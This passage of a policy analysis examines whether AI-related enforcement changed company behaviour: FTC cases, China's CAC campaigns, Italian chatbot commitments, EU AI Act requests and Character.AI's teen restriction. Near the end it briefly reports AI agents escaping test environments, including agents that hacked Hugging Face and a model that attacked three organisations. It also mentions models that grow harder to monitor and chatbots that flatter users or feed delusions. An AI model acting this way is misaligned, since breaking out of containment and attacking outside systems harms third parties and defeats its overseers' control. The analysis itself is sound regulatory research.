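Researchers could look for an effect in share prices with an event study, which compares how a company's shares move around an announcement with how they would normally have moved. If investors thought the FTC's cases would hurt companies with bold AI claims, those shares should have fallen more than others on 25 September 2024. But a small effect would be hard to detect. If such shares typically move by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, an average across 50 companies has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, and more if AI shares tend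 to rise and fall together. Most of the companies the FTC charged also had no listed shares. And a fall in price would show only that investors expected trouble, not whether companies corrected their claims to avoid it.

A researcher could get closer to what companies do by checking whether phrases such as "fully automated" became rarer in annual reports, earnings calls or advertisements after the cases. But it would be hard to separate the FTC's influence from other causes. Listed companies also had to worry about the SEC and shareholder lawsuits. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has been objecting to AI claims too, including advertisements for features that don't exist yet and demonstrations that the product can't reliably repeat. And a company may drop a phrase simply because everyone else is using it.

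A further problem, specific to AI, is that products improved so fast after 2024 that some false claims may have become true. A company that said in both 2024 and 2026 that its software could handle customer calls without human help might have been lying only the first time. The share of false claims could therefore fall sharply even if no company changed what it said.

The wording of a claim also doesn't show whether the company has evidence for it. Changing "replaces your lawyer" to "helps you draft documents" is a real correction. A word count would also show a correction if Workado changed "98% accurate" to "highly accurate", but the new claim would mislead buyers of its detector just as badly. Researchers would have to test the products to tell the difference.

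A fairly good study is still possible using archived web pages, as it is for the Australian privacy sweep. Researchers could collect the home pages of privately owned legal chatbots from August 2024 and August 2025, and count how many claimed to equal or replace a lawyer. Similar chatbots sold only outside the United States could serve as the comparison group. Leaving out listed companies would remove much of the influence of shareholder lawsuits, but the SEC's cases against start-up founders could still explain any change.

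### Two ways to read the continued cases

Fleischaker reads the record as sustained enforcement. Cases continued after Operation AI Comply, which companies may have taken for a one-time push. They continued under new leadership, even though the government otherwise wanted to lighten the burden on AI. DLA Piper's 13 cases average about one every two months. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a steady supply of cases like this would keep firms careful.

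The same cases may also mean that companies ignored the FTC's warnings. The FTC says that Air AI had been making deceptive claims since at least February 2023, the month the agency first warned about AI hype. The agency sued to stop those claims eleven months after announcing Operation AI Comply, so the warning and the publicity seem to have had little effect on that company.

The number of cases depends on how many lawyers the FTC assigns to AI as well as on how many companies break the law, so it can't show whether the operation changed companies' behavior. Cases also take a long time. The DoNotPay order covers people who subscribed from 2021 to 2023, so a case the FTC announces in 2026 may concern conduct from before the operation began.

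The risk to any one company is low. If 10,000 companies sold AI products to Americans and the FTC brought between five and six cases a year, the average company would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of facing one in a given year. If it had to pay as much as DoNotPay did, its expected payment would be roughly $100 a year. This estimate leaves out legal fees, lost customers and SEC cases, and companies that advertise prominently run a greater risk. But a company that considered only what it might have to pay the FTC would not drop a profitable claim over $100 a year.

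The case for an effect is therefore strongest for established software companies, which can easily remove a doubtful claim and have more to lose than the settlement, and weakest for the storefront schemes, whose owners often had little money left for the FTC to take.

Both administrations have punished false claims about AI, mostly by unanimous votes, so software companies have good reason to expect the next one to do the same. The restriction on Rytr's product feature depended on a single vote and was reversed when the majority changed. A company worried about the FTC would therefore do best to correct its advertising and wait before rebuilding its product.

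## China's time-limited campaigns against AI misuse

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave AI companies notice of its checks, unlike the FTC. In April 2025 and April 2026, it announced how many months it would spend checking AI products and what its officials would look for, including unregistered models and missing labels. These are the clearest examples of announced sweeps aimed at AI products, but almost all the evidence on their results comes from the CAC itself.

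### How a campaign works

Both campaigns are part of the CAC's Qinglang ("Clear and Bright") series, which targets several online problems each year. According to China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025), the first phase of the three-month 2025 campaign dealt with illegal AI applications, labelling and platforms' ability to detect AI content. The second dealt with people who used AI to spread rumours or pornography. The four-month 2026 campaign also dealt first with AI products and then with what people made with them.

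Local offices do much of the checking, and their methods vary. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, Beijing's office combined companies' own checks with patrols, software screening and tips. Guangdong's office inspected companies on site and summoned some for formal talks. Zhejiang's office had companies retest their models frequently as they fixed them.

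The CAC publishes totals after a campaign phase, sometimes with examples. Its September 2026 report listed seven kinds of breach, from AI parodies of classic novels to chatbots that produced sexual material, but masked part of every offender's name, so that one product appears only as "N\*\*t". Other sellers could learn from the report what officials punish, but not whether the offenders were companies like themselves, which they could learn from OSHA's press releases.

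For these products, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for sellers that refused to correct the problem, so other sellers could wait for officials to contact them without risking these penalties.

### The rules behind the campaigns

The campaigns enforce duties that apply all year. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model must register the app with the local CAC office. Scholars disagree about whether these requirements amount to a licensing system, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains.

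The labelling rule spreads responsibility more widely. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, AI services must put a visible label on output that might confuse people and a hidden identifier in every file. App stores must check that the apps they carry comply. Social media platforms must look for hidden identifiers and other signs of AI, and add a label if the user has not. Users must declare AI content when they post it.

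A customer may ask for output without the visible label, but the hidden identifier must stay. Dreamina, ByteDance's image generator, visibly marks pictures for free users but not for paying users. An inspector who looked only for visible labels could therefore mistake a lawful picture for a breach.

The labelling rule took effect on 1 September 2025 after a six-month grace period (Qiao, 2025, *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*). The 2025 campaign fell within that period, so when Alibaba, the video platform Kuaishou and the AI developer MiniMax worked on hidden labels that spring, they may have been responding to the campaign, preparing for the rule, or both. A 2023 rule already required labels but left out much of the technical detail.

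### Why the totals don't measure compliance

Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025) gives the totals for the first phase of the 2025 campaign. The timeline of that campaign in Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) ends with the first phase. The CAC published the 2026 figures.

| Phase | AI products dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts dealt with |
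|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| First phase, 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | Over 2,400 websites, apps and other products | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The number of products in the first phase rose fourfold in a year, partly because the CAC reported after 67 days in 2026, compared with 51 in 2025. At the 2025 pace, 67 days would have brought the total to about 4,600. Officials also had more to enforce because the labelling rule had taken effect.

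The market also grew, with the number of services and apps on the official registers rising from 672 at the end of June 2025 to 917 four months later. A fourfold rise in breaches would mean that a larger share of products broke the rules only if the whole market grew less than fourfold between the campaigns. The registers don't show whether it did, because they leave out the unregistered products that the campaign targeted.

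It isn't clear what the CAC counted. In 2026 it used the word *chuzhi* (处置), which can mean anything from ordering a correction to shutting a product down. For 2025, Digital Policy Alert reports that the authorities removed 3,500 products, while Jiang writes of 3,500 "violations" involving products. A single app could account for several violations.

Local figures make the national totals harder to interpret. By 12 June 2025, Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 AI agents (often small chatbots built on a larger company's platform) and more than 820,000 posts, according to TechNode (2025). Eight days later, the CAC reported 3,500 products and 960,000 items for the whole country. If Shanghai's figures are part of those totals, one city accounted for more than three-quarters of the products. If four more cities had each found as many, the national total would have been 14,300, even if no company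 had behaved worse.

Platforms in Zhejiang blocked or removed 25.5 million items and user queries, about 27 times the national total for content. The CAC must have left most of these out of that total, perhaps because it did not count queries that a chatbot refused to answer.

The totals are also small compared with the amount of material online. OCPL compares the 960,000 items the CAC cleared in about two months with the more than 130 million videos people upload to the Chinese internet every day. Most of those videos are presumably lawful, so the comparison doesn't show how many breaches officials missed. But the totals don't show that someone who posts an unlabelled video runs a high risk of being caught.

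### What companies are said to have changed

The product changes matter more here than the totals. Digital Policy Alert reports that in 2025 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, began simulating attacks on its own systems, and the social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) adjusted its models to reduce risks. Tencent rejected or removed products that broke the rules.

The CAC's report on the first phase of 2026 describes changes that individual companies made. Huawei added a check to its app store to confirm that generative AI apps had met their registration and labelling duties. Zhipu, an AI developer, built a model to review long conversations in which a user's harmless-looking questions turn into a harmful request. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek added software to detect suspicious material while it collects and prepares training data, and Alibaba improved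 its matching of known illegal content.

Xinhua reports that in the second phase, the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also rechecked apps they already carried. Without rechecks, a developer could pass the initial check and then remove the labels in a later update.

The app-store checks are the most likely of these changes to last. Huawei designs the check once, and it then applies to every new app, including those from small developers who never heard of the campaign. Maintaining the check takes some staff time, but Huawei loses little by turning away an unregistered chatbot. Once the campaign is over, companies have more reason to loosen a chatbot filter than Huawei has to drop its check.

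The labelling rule had required app stores to check labelling since September 2025. If Huawei added its check only during the 2026 campaign, the rule alone had not got it to comply for eight months. But the CAC gives no dates for the companies' changes and no measurements from before and after them. Companies also have a reason to tell their regulator that its campaign prompted work they had already planned.

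Companies also change products outside the campaigns. In February 2026, more than two months before the next Qinglang campaign on AI, many people complained that Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, was copying the faces of public figures. Its operators suspended the use of real images and videos as reference material, according to Yicai's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*.

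### Did more companies register?

Registration is one of the few duties for which figures are published regularly. MLex (2025) reports the figures at the end of June 2025, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) gives the new entries for September and October and the totals on 1 November. The figures for July and August can be calculated by subtraction.

| Period in 2025 | Services filed with the CAC, per month | Apps registered locally, per month |
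|---|---|---|
| April to June | 31 | 25 |
| July and August | 50 | 19 |
| September and October | 37 | 18 |

Filings sped up just after the first phase, which targeted unregistered products. This could be a delayed effect of the campaign, because a company that applied in May would first have had to pass the security assessment. But app registrations slowed over the same months. If the campaign had frightened small developers into registering, registrations should have sped up, since those developers' apps use models that have already been filed. The figures also reflect how fast officials processed applications and how many new products companies launched.

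Local offices punished some unregistered products that year. Shanghai's office penalised three AI applications, and Zhejiang's ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not passed a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). These cases show that officials enforced the duty to register, but not how many other developers registered because of them.

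### Tests of labelling

Nobody appears to have published a test that used the same method to measure labelling on Chinese platforms before and after a campaign. The closest evidence is two informal checks that OCPL describes. In February 2026, shortly after the CAC had ordered platforms to act on unlabelled AI content, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk still found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu. In early June, about five weeks into the 2026 campaign, Qian found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu and on the video channels of the messaging app WeChat.

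These checks show that the problem persisted, but not whether it had shrunk, because neither researcher reports what share of videos had the problem. The researchers could also count only videos that looked AI-generated to them, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes.

In May 2026 the CAC made labelling compulsory before publishing a short video, as Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports. The person posting must choose one of six options, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed". In another test about a month later, reporters from the state broadcaster tried to post on 12 platforms. According to 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), ten had the compulsory menu, while the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let the reporters post without it.

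It is a good result that ten of the 12 companies passed, although the CAC had been guiding all of them through a trial since March. But the reporters tested only whether the menu existed. A user can still choose "no label needed" for an AI video, and the platform then has to detect the false declaration.

Platforms often can't do this, because the hidden identifier may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or exports a video through editing software. They then rely on detection software and human reviewers. OCPL cites commercial detectors that recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that someone had partly altered with AI. A platform could therefore follow every instruction during a campaign and still leave much AI content unlabelled.

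A better test would be to post known AI content on the platforms and record whether they label it. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms in the West and found that about 30% received a label. Researchers could post similar files on Chinese platforms in March, July and November, and delete them after recording the result. They would need to include files without the hidden identifier, because platforms may label most files that still have it but often miss those from which someone has removed it.

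### Relapse, or no end to the checks

The 2025 campaign was due to end in late July. Its second phase targeted people who used AI to impersonate others. By mid-November, the CAC was dealing with more than 11,000 accounts that had impersonated public figures, many of them to sell goods, according to Bird & Bird. Later that month, it punished several apps for missing labels. TechNode (2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in another action on unlabelled AI content.

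Critics can fairly call this a sign that the first campaign had no lasting effect on many offenders, but the CAC doesn't say whether the same people were responsible. Someone who loses an account can open another, and AI software can now register and run accounts by itself. From January to April 2026, Xiaohongshu alone dealt with more than 800,000 accounts run by AI, according to OCPL. Closing such an account may stop its owner for only a few minutes, while a developer whose app disappears from the main app stores loses much more.

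Repeated enforcement also left companies few quiet months in which to relapse. Between January and mid-May 2026, the CAC took down more than 520,000 videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts in a drive to standardise the labels on short videos, according to Yicai (2026). MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that six large platforms added labels to more than 600,000 videos in one month of that drive. Platform managers who follow the news can therefore expect checks to continue after an AI campaign's published end date.

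OCPL argues that the system is meant to work this way. Perfect labelling is impossible, so officials tolerate some breaches and use repeated campaigns to stop them from becoming too common. This explanation is plausible, and the campaigns resemble the repeated environmental inspections that seem to have restrained large polluters. But if the campaigns work because they are repeated, a country that ran a single four-month sweep shouldn't expect the same result.

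Both approaches may fail to stop fakes that spread quickly. On the morning of 26 August 2026, in the last days of the campaign, a mudslide struck the border crossing at Gyirong in Tibet. Fake AI pictures of it were online by that evening, and the most popular post on the social network Weibo got more than 8,000 likes, according to 快科技's *在接下来70%的人生里 我可能都要问“是AI做的吗？”* (2026).

### Labelled frauds and lawful jokes

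In autumn 2026 a series of AI-generated boys called "Xiaohai", presented as poor and lonely, appeared in short videos, telling viewers about their hard lives and selling goods. Many older viewers bought the goods to help, and some travelled alone by train to visit the boys. In the *Workers' Daily* commentary *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, Zhang Limei (2026) points out that the accounts had labelled their videos as AI-generated. The label was small, and some viewers didn't notice it or know what it meant. Zhang argues that it made the fraud look compliant.

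These accounts would have passed a check for labels while doing the harm that labels were supposed to prevent. The CAC responded with another sweep, a two-month campaign against false personas in short videos. This campaign targets something closer to the harm, but officials and platforms will find violations harder to identify because they have to establish who is behind an account and whether the story is true.

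Campaigns also remove or penalise things that do little harm. The CAC's published examples of "digital swill" and distorted classics include accounts that used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West*. The same totals include fake disaster footage and cruel videos about children, which are much easier to justify removing. Nobody can tell from the figures how many of the 5.61 million items were fraud and how many were harmless jokes.

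Vague targets and imperfect detectors also affect people who don't use AI. According to OCPL, users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that their own writing has been flagged as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it. The platforms can correct such mistakes if they employ people to hear complaints, but during a campaign they have more reason to worry about missing AI videos than about wrongly flagging artists.

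Local offices may face a similar temptation if their superiors judge them by totals. An office could spend a month checking whether one popular chatbot is safe for children, or use the same staff to close a thousand copycat accounts. Closing the accounts would look far better in the phase report. But Zhejiang's office went through compliance problems with large platforms one at a time in 2026, so officials don't work only for the totals. The CAC could encourage more work of this kind by reporting how many products passed a second test some months later.

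### What depends on China's political system

Other governments could copy the timetable, the published targets and the checks in app stores, but would find it much harder to copy the CAC's powers. The CAC, which is also an office of the Communist Party, writes and enforces many of the rules, can order platforms to remove content, and reports on its own success. In the United States, courts would probably stop a regulator that tried to remove AI stories for their "harmful values", because the constitution protects most fiction.

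Xinhua's account of the 2026 campaign names ten large platforms that strengthened their detection systems. They had little choice but to cooperate publicly, and a Chinese company that thought the CAC had exaggerated its results would take a risk by saying so. In a country with independent courts and a freer press, companies could challenge both the orders and the figures. A sweep there would probably move more slowly, but outsiders could more easily find out what it had achieved.

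Even in China, the outcome depends on more than orders from senior leaders. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Xi Jinping and other senior leaders have not been the main people shaping the country's AI rules. Provincial offices assess models with different degrees of rigour, and platforms have their own reasons to be strict or lenient. Xiaohongshu goes after AI-run accounts partly because its users come to hear from real people. A platform that earns its money from traffic has less reason to look for these accounts, and would probably need another campaign to make it do so.

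## Deadlines, information requests and joint checks outside China

Regulators outside China have mostly sent AI companies questions with a deadline for answering them. They have rarely published a list of faults and a set number of months for checking them, as the CAC does. A deadline for answers puts less pressure on a company to change its products than an inspection does, because the company can meet the deadline without changing them.

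| Action | Made public | Who had to respond | Deadline | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders on companion chatbots | September 2025 | 7 companies | 45 days | Answers about effects on children and teenagers |
| Letter from state attorneys general | December 2025 | 13 companies | 16 January 2026 | A commitment to add safeguards |
| California's pricing sweep | January 2026 | Unnamed retailers, grocers and hotels | Not reported | Information about prices based on personal data |
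| Joint influencer sweep | Results in July 2026 | 228 influencers checked | None | Clear labels on advertising and AI content |
| Italian chatbot cases | Closed in 2026 | 3 companies | 120 days | Warnings that answers may be wrong |
| First EU requests under the AI Act | August 2026 | More than 30 companies | Not reported | Answers about copyright and, from some, safety |
| FTC industry inquiry | September 2026 | Leading AI developers and a research group | Not reported | Information and testimony |

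Nobody appears to have published tests comparing the products before and after any of these actions. The known results are mostly promises and a few changes that users can see. If a chatbot invents medical advice, its maker could promise a regulator to deal with the problem, add an on-screen warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, or improve the chatbot so that it invents less. Only the improvement would make the answers better, and an outsider would have to test the chatbot to confirm it.

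### A joint check of influencers

About 20 members of ICPEN, an international network of more than 80 consumer authorities, jointly checked social media influencers between 23 March and 8 April 2026. According to Latvia's authority, the CRPC, 92% of the 228 influencers published commercial content, but only one in five disclosed it consistently. The EU's 2023 influencer sweep also found that only one in five did so. The two samples came from different sets of countries, but there is no sign of progress.

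The authorities also looked for AI labels. NATCP's *Consumer protection authorities around the world have investigated the activities of influencers* (2026), a press release from Hungary's consumer authority, reports that they found 34 virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with their own accounts. Of these, 65% clearly disclosed that they were not human, but 53% had promoted products in a way that could suggest they had tried them. These groups may well overlap, since a character can be openly artificial and still recommend a product as if it had used it.

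The authorities also found 35 creators who used AI-generated content. The press release says 69% "of the influencers in question" failed to disclose this properly, but gives no count. That is almost certainly 24 of the 35, because no whole number out of 34, or out of the 69 in both groups together, rounds to 69%.

With groups this small, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 16 points even if the authorities had chosen the influencers at random. Instead, they chose them to cover different topics and audience sizes. The results are therefore rough estimates for one spring, and a second check would have to show a very large change to be evidence of improvement.

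Neither authority mentions warning influencers before the checks, so the sweep provides no evidence on the value of advance notice. In Latvia, the CRPC reviewed ten influencers, took no further action on seven, kept watching two and opened a case on one. Hungary's two participating authorities reviewed ten influencers each, and the NATCP has publicly included influencers in its inspection programme for 2026. The NATCP could learn more by using those inspections to recheck the same 20 accounts, along with a comparison group.

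The sweep put the burden on people who post AI content, not on the companies whose software could add the labels automatically.

### Italy's chatbot warnings

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, investigated three chatbot providers for failing to warn users clearly that answers could be wrong or invented: DeepSeek of China, Mistral AI of France and Scaleup Yazilim, the Turkish company behind Nova AI. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, the AGCM closed all three cases after the companies made binding commitments, without fining them or finding that they had broken the law. If a company doesn't carry out its commitments within 120 days, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million.

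All three companies agreed to put a warning in the chat itself, because the AGCM did not accept one that appeared only in the terms of service. Mistral also agreed to translate its website and help centre into Italian and to make its terms easier to find, including at login and in app stores. Nova AI's owner agreed to make clear that the service passes users' questions to other companies' models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

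DeepSeek promised the most. Besides adding warnings in Italian, it agreed to train its staff in compliance, report back to the AGCM and invest in reducing the rate of invented answers. The AGCM accepted that current technology can't eliminate such answers. But a promise to invest is hard to enforce without a target, because DeepSeek could keep it by spending the money even if the rate didn't fall.

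No published check seems to confirm that the promised notices appeared. The AGCM judged only the plans when it accepted the commitments, and DeepSeek will write its report itself. Anyone in Italy could check by opening the three chatbots on a computer and a phone, taking screenshots, and repeating this a few months later.

If the warnings did appear, they will probably last. They cost almost nothing to keep, and a smaller rival has little reason to fear that a warning will drive customers away, because ChatGPT has long displayed a similar one. But the warnings may not achieve much. Lawyers have continued to cite court cases that chatbots invented, even though ChatGPT tells its users to check important information.

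Researchers could measure the two kinds of commitment separately. To test the notice, they could show the same wrong answer to two groups of users, one with the warning and one without, and count how many in each group checked the answer elsewhere. To test DeepSeek's technical promise, they could ask the chatbot several hundred factual questions in Italian at the start and end of a year, and ask rival chatbots the same questions for comparison.

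### Questions from American regulators

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm, make money from users' attention, approve the characters that people talk to, enforce age limits and use what people tell a chatbot. The orders did not require the companies to change their products.

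The FTC can publish what it learns, though this may take years. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A report on AI products that took that long would be out of date when it was published, because the products change so quickly.

An order may influence a company sooner than that. The company has to describe in writing how it tests its chatbot's effects on children, and managers who find that it does no such testing may decide to start. Similarly, the American factory managers reviewed their environmental programs after reading about another company's fine.

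Some of the seven companies changed their products for teenagers in the following months. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. But OpenAI had promised the controls a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, before the FTC sent its orders. The orders therefore can't have caused the promise, though they might have made OpenAI keep it more promptly.

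A year later the FTC turned to the whole industry. A senior official told reporters on 30 September 2026 that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The official also named METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The FTC's chairman already had concerns about the companies, but the matter became more urgent after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

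The companies therefore knew about the demands before receiving them. They could usefully spend the time improving how they isolate their agents during tests. Advance notice is less risky here than before a restaurant inspection, because the FTC is asking about past events, and a company that destroyed or rewrote its records of them would be in much worse trouble.

Even so, it will be hard to tell what the inquiry changed. The companies had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House one day earlier (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). If they now test their agents more carefully, the reason may be the inquiry, the accord, or alarm at what their own software did in July.

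In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, audits by independent auditors who could publish their findings freely, and a way of telling users when a chatbot had exposed them to harmful answers. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these steps.

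Five weeks is enough time to make a commitment, but not to set up an independent audit. Even if all 13 companies had agreed, the attorneys general would have had only promises, without evidence about the chatbots. The letter carried no penalty of its own. Its force came from each attorney general's power to sue under state consumer law, so a company that refused would have given dozens of offices a reason to look at it more closely.

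California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called his action of 27 January 2026 a sweep, but it too consisted of letters with questions. He asked retail, grocery and hotel businesses with a large online presence whether they used data such as shopping history, browsing and location to set prices for individual customers. He also asked about their pricing experiments and what they told the public. California's privacy law limits the use of personal data to purposes customers would reasonably expect.

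In pricing, for example, a company can add a notice without changing its practice. Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that set prices using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to disclose this beside the price. A shop could add such a notice in California and keep charging a loyal customer more. To check whether it had stopped, testers would have to send shoppers with different browsing histories to the same product at the same time and compare the prices.

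Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative ran a similar check with volunteers on the grocery service Instacart, and reported in December 2025 that people saw different prices for the same item in the same store. Instacart said its price tests did not use personal data, but it ended them later that month. That was five weeks before California's sweep began, so someone who first looked at Instacart in February might have wrongly credited the sweep with the change.

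### The first requests under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. News agencies reported its first requests for information on 1 September, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler says the Commission's AI Office had been very cooperative until then.

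The reports also differ on who received the requests. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* (2026) says about 30 companies were asked about safety, transparency and copyright, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to dozens. The best source is Euractiv's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It confirms the figure of about 30 only for copyright, on which the Commission questioned more than 30 companies. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name.

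Virkkunen said that the companies that received copyright questions had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Focusing on such companies is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it means that the 30 companies are not typical of the industry. Their lapses also suggest that the standing rule and informal questions had not been enough to make them comply.

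This part of the EU's action would be easy to evaluate because the forms are public. A researcher could count the developers that had published one by 23 August, count again in December and a year later, and adjust for the trend before the requests. But a published form can be too vague to be useful, and Euractiv had already found that many companies published only cursory information.

The Commission's safety questions concern practices that outsiders can't see: how developers protect a model from theft by people or by another AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from others, and how they monitor a model after release. A company can describe excellent procedures in its answers even if its engineers ignore them. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be a better check on the answers than more questions.

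A company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine only if it fails to answer a second one too, so a developer that cared only about penalties would wait for the second request. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The European Commission publicly warned developers about these powers. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

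OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information about these breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the EU's AI rules.

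*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the demands described here, this request comes closest to asking for evidence of change, but the companies will be describing their own work. Several campaign groups and researchers made this objection in an open letter that Uuk summarises, and they want the EU to be able to verify what developers say, for example about test results and computing power.

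Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. An investigation would be a stronger threat than a questionnaire, but the companies have a possible defence because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. A company that thinks it has an even chance of winning on that point would expect half the fine.

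OpenAI and Anthropic also had strong reasons to improve their security before the Commission wrote to them. An AI developer whose agents break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits and losing business customers, so a drop in incidents would not show that the Commission had caused it. Radiocor cites an observatory that counted more than 300 cases of AI acting out of control in July, but like the totals from China's campaigns, that count is a poor measure of company behavior.

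### Why did Character.AI shut out teenagers?

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such conversations with invented characters were the service's main attraction. The decision was one of the largest product changes any AI company had made to protect children. It came seven weeks after the FTC's orders, but the FTC was only one of several sources of pressure on the company.

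| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 21 May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC announces its orders to seven companies |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and other parents testify in the US Senate, and more families sue |
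| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces its restriction |
| 25 November 2025 | The company's own deadline for ending the chats |

The FTC's orders gave companies 45 days to reply, and Character.AI acted 48 days after the announcement. It also acted within a day of the Senate bill. Either event, viewed alone, looks like the cause, and the shorter gap makes the bill look even more convincing.

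The dates rule out some simple explanations. The introduction of the Senate bill can't have started the work, because the company said it would estimate users' ages with its own software as well as an outside service, and such software takes time to build. The company may have known that the bill was coming, though. The first lawsuit was evidently not enough either, since the company responded to the early cases with a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents. But the lawsuits became more dangerous to the company after the judge's ruling in May and the new cases in September, so they could still have been the main reason.

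California's new law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI could have complied without the restriction and kept its teenage users. It might have expected stricter laws to follow, as the Senate bill suggested.

The company itself gave as reasons news reports, questions from regulators, and the views of safety experts and parents. A company facing several lawsuits has an incentive to word such statements carefully, and would be unwise to write that it had been losing in court.

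None of the other six companies that received the FTC's orders ended open-ended chat for all under-18s that autumn, so the orders alone were apparently not enough to produce such a step. The comparison is limited, though, because Character.AI was in a different position. It sells conversation with characters and had more families suing it over those conversations, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant that teenagers also use for homework. According to Character.AI's chief executive, under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it could give them up without losing most of its business.

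No comparison group differed from Character.AI only in having received no FTC order. Companion apps that received no order had not faced the same lawsuits and publicity, and some, such as Replika, were already meant for adults only.

The restriction may not have had a single cause. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the company earned $3 million a month from teenagers, and that the lawsuits, the FTC and the prospect of new laws each added $1.2 million a month to what it expected to lose by keeping them. Any two of these pressures would add up to $2.4 million, so the company would restrict teenagers only under all three, which add up to $3.6 million. Each pressure would then have been necessary, and a more precise timeline would not identify one of them as the cause.

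Whether the restriction worked is a separate question that researchers can answer more easily. The statement of 29 October was a promise of change, and a 15-year-old who gave her real age after 25 November and found the chat closed would have seen that change. A proper test would also need testers to pose as 25-year-olds while writing like 15-year-olds, because teenagers who want to keep talking to a favourite character will lie about their age. The testers should also check how many real adults the software locks out.

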